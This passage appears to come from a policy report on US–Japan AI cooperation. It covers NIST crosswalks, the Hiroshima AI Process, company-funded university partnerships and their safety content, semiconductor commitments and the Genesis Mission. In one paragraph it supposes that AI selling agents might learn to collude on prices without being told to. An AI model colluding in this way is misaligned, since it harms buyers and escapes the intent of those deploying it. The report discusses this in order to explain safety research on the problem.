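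NIST has also adopted the Trump administration's term for AI. Its web page on AI is now called *Super intelligence*, though the framework listed there keeps its old title. In November 2026 it published draft terminology for attacks on what it now calls "SI systems" (NIST, 2026). A new edition of the terminology crosswalk would have to account for this change of term.

No such edition had appeared on NIST's list by mid-2026, though other organisations have updated their crosswalks. Singapore added one with the generative AI profile in May 2025, and an American standards body revised its comparison with an international standard on AI risk that August. The Japanese crosswalk still refers to the Guidelines of April 2024. Waiting for NIST's revision would be a sensible reason not to update it now, but it does not explain why the institutes left out the first two Japanese revisions.

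The number of companies that use the crosswalk is unknown. While preparing the 2026 edition, the ministries surveyed businesses on how far they use the Guidelines, according to their paper on the update, but a company can easily follow the Guidelines without opening the crosswalk. DataGuidance brought the second table to the attention of compliance staff, but its summary of the row on decommissioning describes the row on diversity instead, so even specialists evidently find the table easy to misread.

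### The Hiroshima AI Process after April 2024

The Guidelines also include material from the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that both leaders promised to advance. Part 2.D contains its guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, and the ministries write that businesses "should act in accordance with" them. Eleven of the principles were originally for developers of advanced AI, and others should apply them where relevant and appropriate. They include assessing risks before and after release, reporting a system's limits publicly and sharing information about incidents. A twelfth concerns responsible use. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 概要* (2026) shows that the code of conduct is in an appendix for developers.

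As a result, the crosswalk also connects the NIST framework to the G7 texts, at least indirectly. Thirteen of its 39 rows cite Part 2.D. The row on incidents, for example, points to the principles on finding problems after release and on sharing information about them. But the connection is incomplete, because no row cites the sixth principle, which calls for robust security controls, including cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.

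The two governments had promised to win more endorsements for the process. In May 2024, Kishida launched a Friends Group of countries that support it. The main step for companies was a reporting framework, which the G7 agreed on in December 2024. Organisations use it to describe how they follow the code of conduct, and the OECD publishes their answers on its website.

According to MIC and METI, 25 organisations had reported by March 2026, including nine Japanese companies. Twenty-five is a modest number for a process open to developers everywhere, and Japan's 36% share suggests that the host country's encouragement had a large effect. The reports are still useful because customers and journalists can later hold an organisation to what it said publicly about its testing. But the organisations wrote these accounts themselves, and a well-written report does not prove that the testing was careful.

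Japan continues to promote the process. On 21 October 2026, the country discussed AI governance with South Korea in Seoul, with the Hiroshima AI Process as the leading example. The two countries also talked about working with the Global South. *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that both agreed to keep holding such talks. MIC's reference list for the Guidelines (2026) still included the 2023 G7 framework, alongside the NIST framework.

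The G7's attention has shifted towards security, however. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. The chair issued a statement on the most advanced AI, and setting up a high-level expert group was among the options, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Three weeks later, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a meeting hosted by France that advanced AI raises new dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. Jiji Press's report, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan may be looking for a new forum to pursue some of that process's aims.

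The American position in 2026 is harder to establish. The United States helped to write the G7 texts and belongs to the group whose ministers met in October, but a chair's statement is little evidence of how keen each member is. Parts of the texts are now at odds with American policy. The ninth guiding principle names the climate crisis among the challenges that developers should prioritise, and the twelfth warns that AI can worsen disinformation. NIST has orders to remove both subjects from its own framework. These differences make Washington unlikely to do much to win new supporters for the texts as they stand, though they do not amount to a withdrawal from the process.

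## Company-funded university research and semiconductors

Companies pay for the university partnerships, which makes them less vulnerable to policy changes in Washington. The partners signed the agreements at the US Department of Commerce on 9 April 2024, the day before the summit. One agreement pairs the University of Washington in Seattle with the University of Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, and the other pairs Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh with Keio University in Tokyo.

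The arrangement followed a model from the year before. In May 2023, on the sidelines of the G7 summit in Hiroshima, American and Japanese universities signed partnerships in quantum computing and semiconductor engineering. IBM, Google and Micron contributed a combined $210 million, according to the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *The United States and Japan Announce Two New University-Corporate AI Partnerships* (2024). Officials brought the partners together and provided a summit for the announcement, while the companies supplied the money. The University of Tsukuba thanked the US ambassador, Rahm Emanuel, for "considerable efforts" on its behalf, but also said the partnership grew out of several years of cooperation with the University of Washington.

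### How the $110 million divides

GeekWire reported that Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA each pledged $25 million to the Washington–Tsukuba partnership, and that the two universities split the $50 million. Amazon describes the partnership as a ten-year collaboration, so the funding averages $5 million a year for the two universities combined. The money is meant to cover research grants, fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, a ten-week summer programme for undergraduates and a three-week entrepreneurship course.

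That leaves $60 million for CMU and Keio. Their backers are Microsoft, the chip designer Arm, its majority owner SoftBank Group, and nine Japanese companies. Keio University's *Event Report on the Keio-CMU AI Research Workshop 2025* (2025) lists the nine as ITOCHU Techno-Solutions, Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, Sony Research, Toyota Systems, KDDI, NEC, SoftBank Corp., Tokio Marine and TOPPAN. CMU said in 2024 that its own funding would come from Arm, Microsoft and SoftBank Group, so the nine probably pay mainly for the work at Keio.

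In May 2025, Arm and SoftBank Group promised CMU $15.5 million as their share, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Arm and SoftBank Group Contribute USD 15.5 Million to Advance AI* (2025). If they give nothing more, Microsoft and the nine Japanese companies will have to provide the remaining $44.5 million. The Keio AI Research Center, which runs the Japanese side, is due to operate until 31 March 2029, according to Keio University's *Keio AI Research Center* (2026).

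Some of the support comes in kind. Arm gives CMU researchers access to its chip designs and tools, and researchers in Washington and Tsukuba can request computing time. It is unclear how much of this help counts towards the $110 million, which matters because an hour of cloud computing costs Amazon less to provide than it would cost a university to buy.

### Who chooses the projects

In its *Call for proposals*, the Washington–Tsukuba partnership, now called the Cross-Pacific AI Initiative (X-PAI), asked for letters of intent by 15 November 2024. It invited some of the applicants to send full proposals by 19 March 2025. Committees with experts from both universities then recommended the best. The sponsoring companies made the final choice and decided whether to support each project with a gift, computing time or sponsored research. Grants are worth $125,000 to $400,000 a year for two years.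 X-PAI judges proposals on their ability to "advance our research interests", affect AI technology and meet clear deliverables, and it encourages joint papers with Amazon and NVIDIA scientists.

Keio and CMU have no comparable public procedure, but the companies have a say in the research agenda. One aim of the April 2025 workshop was to work with the companies to create research themes that reflect "industry needs". That September, Keio's leaders and company representatives travelled to Pittsburgh, partly to match the companies' interests with CMU's research themes, according to Keio University's *Report on Visit to Carnegie Mellon University to Deepen Partnership* (2025).

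Those interests vary widely. In Keio University's September 2024 press release on the centre's opening, Tokio Marine says it hopes to apply AI to accidents and disasters and to develop better insurance products. Toyota Systems wants to contribute to cars and mobility. SoftBank Corp. looks ahead to artificial superintelligence as a means of human evolution. None of these companies asks for research on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

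### What the money had produced by 2026

X-PAI's *2025 Funded Projects* lists eight projects. Three concern health care: detecting pneumonia in older adults with a smartphone, diagnosing and treating sleep disorders, and monitoring patients in nursing care. The others deal with supply chains for perishable goods, robots that assist people in ageing societies, training robots from video, technology to support social interaction, and trustworthy AI. Five projects have researchers from both the University of Washington and the University of Tsukuba, two have researchers only from Washington, and one has researchers only from Tsukuba.

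At the advertised rates, the eight projects together cost between $1 million and $3.2 million a year. This is within the average of $5 million and leaves money for fellowships and courses.

X-PAI's *News* page lists a launch ceremony in April 2025, followed mostly by seminars. Some cover the funded projects, including two by Washington researchers at Tsukuba's sleep institute in 2026. Two others taught researchers to use Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The University of Tsukuba has also been planning an AI education and research building, due for completion in 2026.

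The clearest result at CMU is eight doctoral fellowships, four for one year and four for two. Kohlhaas (2025), in *Eight Carnegie Mellon Students Named SoftBank Group–Arm Fellows*, reports that faculty nominate the fellows and that the money covers tuition, a stipend and research costs. The fellows' research subjects include household robots that adapt to their owners and laboratory systems that learn from failed experiments. CMU and Keio researchers are also collaborating on robots that can better assess their own abilities. About 100 people attended the April 2025 workshop, where students and companies presented 20 posters.

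Papers are harder to attribute to the partnership. X-PAI's grants run for two years from 2025, so many of the results should appear in 2026 and 2027. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) deals with predicting what other agents will do, which is close to the subject of the trustworthy AI project, but this does not prove that the partnership paid for it. The acknowledgements in later papers should make their funding clear, because Amazon and NVIDIA give their grantees a standard statement of support to print.

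### How much of it is safety research

Officials presented the partnerships partly as a contribution to safe AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of leading on "safe and responsible artificial intelligence" at their launch, and Emanuel said the partners could collaborate on ethics as well as technology. X-PAI includes "better safety and transparency" among its general aims. *Call for Proposals* (2024), from CSDE, a University of Washington research centre, lists trustworthy AI as one of five priorities for the first round, alongside robotics, health and ageing, climate, and more efficient models.

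One of the eight projects, "Inferring Strategic Behavior to Ensure Trustworthy Multi-agent AI Systems", clearly falls under that priority. In a multi-agent system, several AI programs deal with one another, for example as buyers and sellers in an online market. Two selling programs might learn to keep prices high without being told to collude, and someone who can infer their strategies from their behaviour is more likely to notice. This safety problem has become more pressing as companies deploy agents in large teams.

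But all five researchers on the project are at the University of Washington, so the most obvious piece of safety research in X-PAI's first round is US–Japan cooperation only in that it draws on a joint fund. At the maximum rate, it would receive $800,000 over two years, less than 1% of the $110 million.

CMU and Keio have four research areas: learning from several languages and kinds of data, robotics, AI that coexists with people, and scientific discovery. None is devoted to safety, but some of the work is relevant to it. CMU expects research on hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, in image analysis. A robot that can detect when a task exceeds its abilities is also less likely to cause an accident, such as dropping a pan of hot oil.

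Some of the fellows' work aims mainly to make AI more capable. Pranjal Aggarwal is developing agents that operate computers and improve themselves by generating new problems to solve. Emmy Liu studies how to train language models on open-ended tasks with more principled feedback. Better feedback could help developers make models behave as intended, but it could equally make them more capable without making them safer. Several of these projects would count as safety research under a broad definition, but little beyond the multi-agent project has finding or preventing harm from AI as its main purpose.

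### The case for company money, and the main worry about it

The practical case for company funding is strong. Modern AI research needs computing power that many university departments can't afford, and Amazon and NVIDIA have plenty of it. The companies also want trained people. Berry's *NVIDIA Joins $110 Million Partnership to Help Universities Teach AI Skills* presents NVIDIA's contribution largely as a way to prepare students to work with AI. Fellowships and summer programmes are useful to students whatever the sponsor's motives. The two governments did not offer $110 million of their own for the same purpose in April 2024, so without company money the programme may well have been much smaller.

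Speed is a weaker argument for company funding in this case, because the first projects started more than a year after the signing, and a government agency could have matched that. The Columbian reported in *Microsoft, Amazon and UW partner with Japan for AI research and expansion* that a vice dean at the University of Washington expected to have the framework running by autumn 2024. X-PAI opened its call that autumn, but it later apologised to applicants for an "unexpected administrative delay" at the sponsoring companies.

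The main worry is that funders decide which questions researchers ask. X-PAI's rules justify this worry, since the sponsors make the final decision on every grant and the criteria include research interests that are at least partly theirs. A researcher who wants the money will naturally propose a subject that Amazon or NVIDIA would like. There is no sign that a sponsor has interfered with a result or blocked a paper.

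Letting sponsors choose the projects does little harm to much of AI safety research. A company that sells household robots, for example, wants them to be reliable and will fund research on that. But such a fund is unlikely to support much research that might embarrass a sponsor, such as work showing that the sponsor's own model helps people plan cyberattacks or that its safeguards are easy to remove. The companies did approve a project on trustworthy AI, which counts in their favour, but independent testing of their products remains a job for bodies such as the AI safety institutes.

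Public co-funding would have been one remedy. Amazon had already tried it with the US National Science Foundation, in a $21 million programme on fairness in AI that supported 34 university teams. That programme put far more money into a safety-related subject than X-PAI's first round did.

### The semiconductor promises

AI depends on advanced chips, and both governments wanted more of them from factories outside China. In the joint statement, they said they intended to establish a joint technology agenda on research and development, design and workforce training. According to the White House fact sheet, Japan's Leading-Edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC) was to prepare the agenda with two American organisations, the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) and the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program. Packaging means joining chips into a single working unit, which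 matters for AI because AI processors need very fast connections to memory.

The governments welcomed the "initiation of discussions" among these bodies, which were to lead to a research roadmap. They set no date for the roadmap and did not promise to publish it. The US Department of Labor also planned to invite Japanese counterparts to workshops on training chip designers and production staff.

The Biden administration had chosen a non-profit organisation, Natcast, to run the NSTC, but in August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared the arrangement unlawful. His department announced that it would take back up to $7.4 billion and put NIST in charge of the money. The packaging programme had also relied on Natcast, to operate a planned pilot facility in Arizona. American chip research continued, but the LSTC lost the organisation it was supposed to plan with, and any roadmap the two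 had drafted by then would have needed a new American partner.

The promise on legacy semiconductors concerned chips made with older processes, which cars, machines and appliances still need in large numbers. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries aimed to share information, coordinate policies and address weaknesses caused by "non-market policies and practices". The phrase is diplomatic language for subsidies and other state support, and China is the obvious target. If subsidised factories sell chips below cost for long enough, their competitors close, and carmakers elsewhere end up depending on a single country. The US Department of Commerce and METI had begun talks on the problem under the regular US–Japan economic dialogue.

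In the most visible later step, the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative opened an investigation in December 2024 into China's support for its legacy chip industry. A year later it found the policies unreasonable and announced a tariff that starts at zero and is due to rise in June 2027. This addresses the problem named in the joint statement, but the United States could have done it without Japan. Officials from the two countries may have exchanged information.

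### RIKEN, Argonne and the Genesis Mission

Government money for joint AI research arrived later and in much larger amounts. It grew out of a little-noticed part of the April 2024 documents, in which the two governments welcomed a memorandum on AI for science between the research institute RIKEN and Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. They also welcomed a new arrangement on high-performance computing and AI between the US Department of Energy, which owns Argonne, and Japan's education and science ministry, MEXT.

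In January 2026 the same department and ministry signed a statement of intent. On 4 June they announced, with METI, that Japan would be the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up science with AI. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*, each country plans to invest $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams from twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese institutions will have access to American supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

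RIKEN has a prominent role in the partnership. Early plans include particle accelerator work and laboratories in which AI and robots run experiments. Argonne is a likely partner for some of these projects because of its existing ties with RIKEN. Shared institutions and ministries are therefore the main link between the 2024 and 2026 efforts, although the U.S. Department of Energy credits the Technology Prosperity Deal, rather than the Kishida–Biden statement, as the basis for the partnership.

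The difference in scale is easiest to see in annual averages:

| Scheme | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Tsukuba | $50 million | 10 years | $5 million |
| CMU–Keio, if spent by March 2029 | About $60 million | About 4.5 years | About $13 million |
| CMU–Keio, if spread over ten years | About $60 million | 10 years | $6 million |
| Genesis Mission partnership | $1 billion | 5 years | $200 million |

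The university partnerships are worth a total of $11 million to $18 million a year, so the Genesis partnership is roughly 11 to 18 times as large. If its money were divided equally, each of the eleven teams would get about $18 million a year, which equals the higher estimate for both university partnerships combined. The teams will receive less than that because part of the money is for computing infrastructure. The $1 billion is also only planned, and both countries' legislatures still have to approve the spending.

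The larger sum does not pay for a larger safety programme. The teams work on quantum information, fusion, biotechnology, materials, particle physics and autonomous laboratories. Autonomous laboratories will raise safety questions of their own, since a system that chooses and runs biology experiments could make something dangerous by mistake or at a user's request. The governments could fund research on such risks from the same budget, but their stated purpose is faster discovery.
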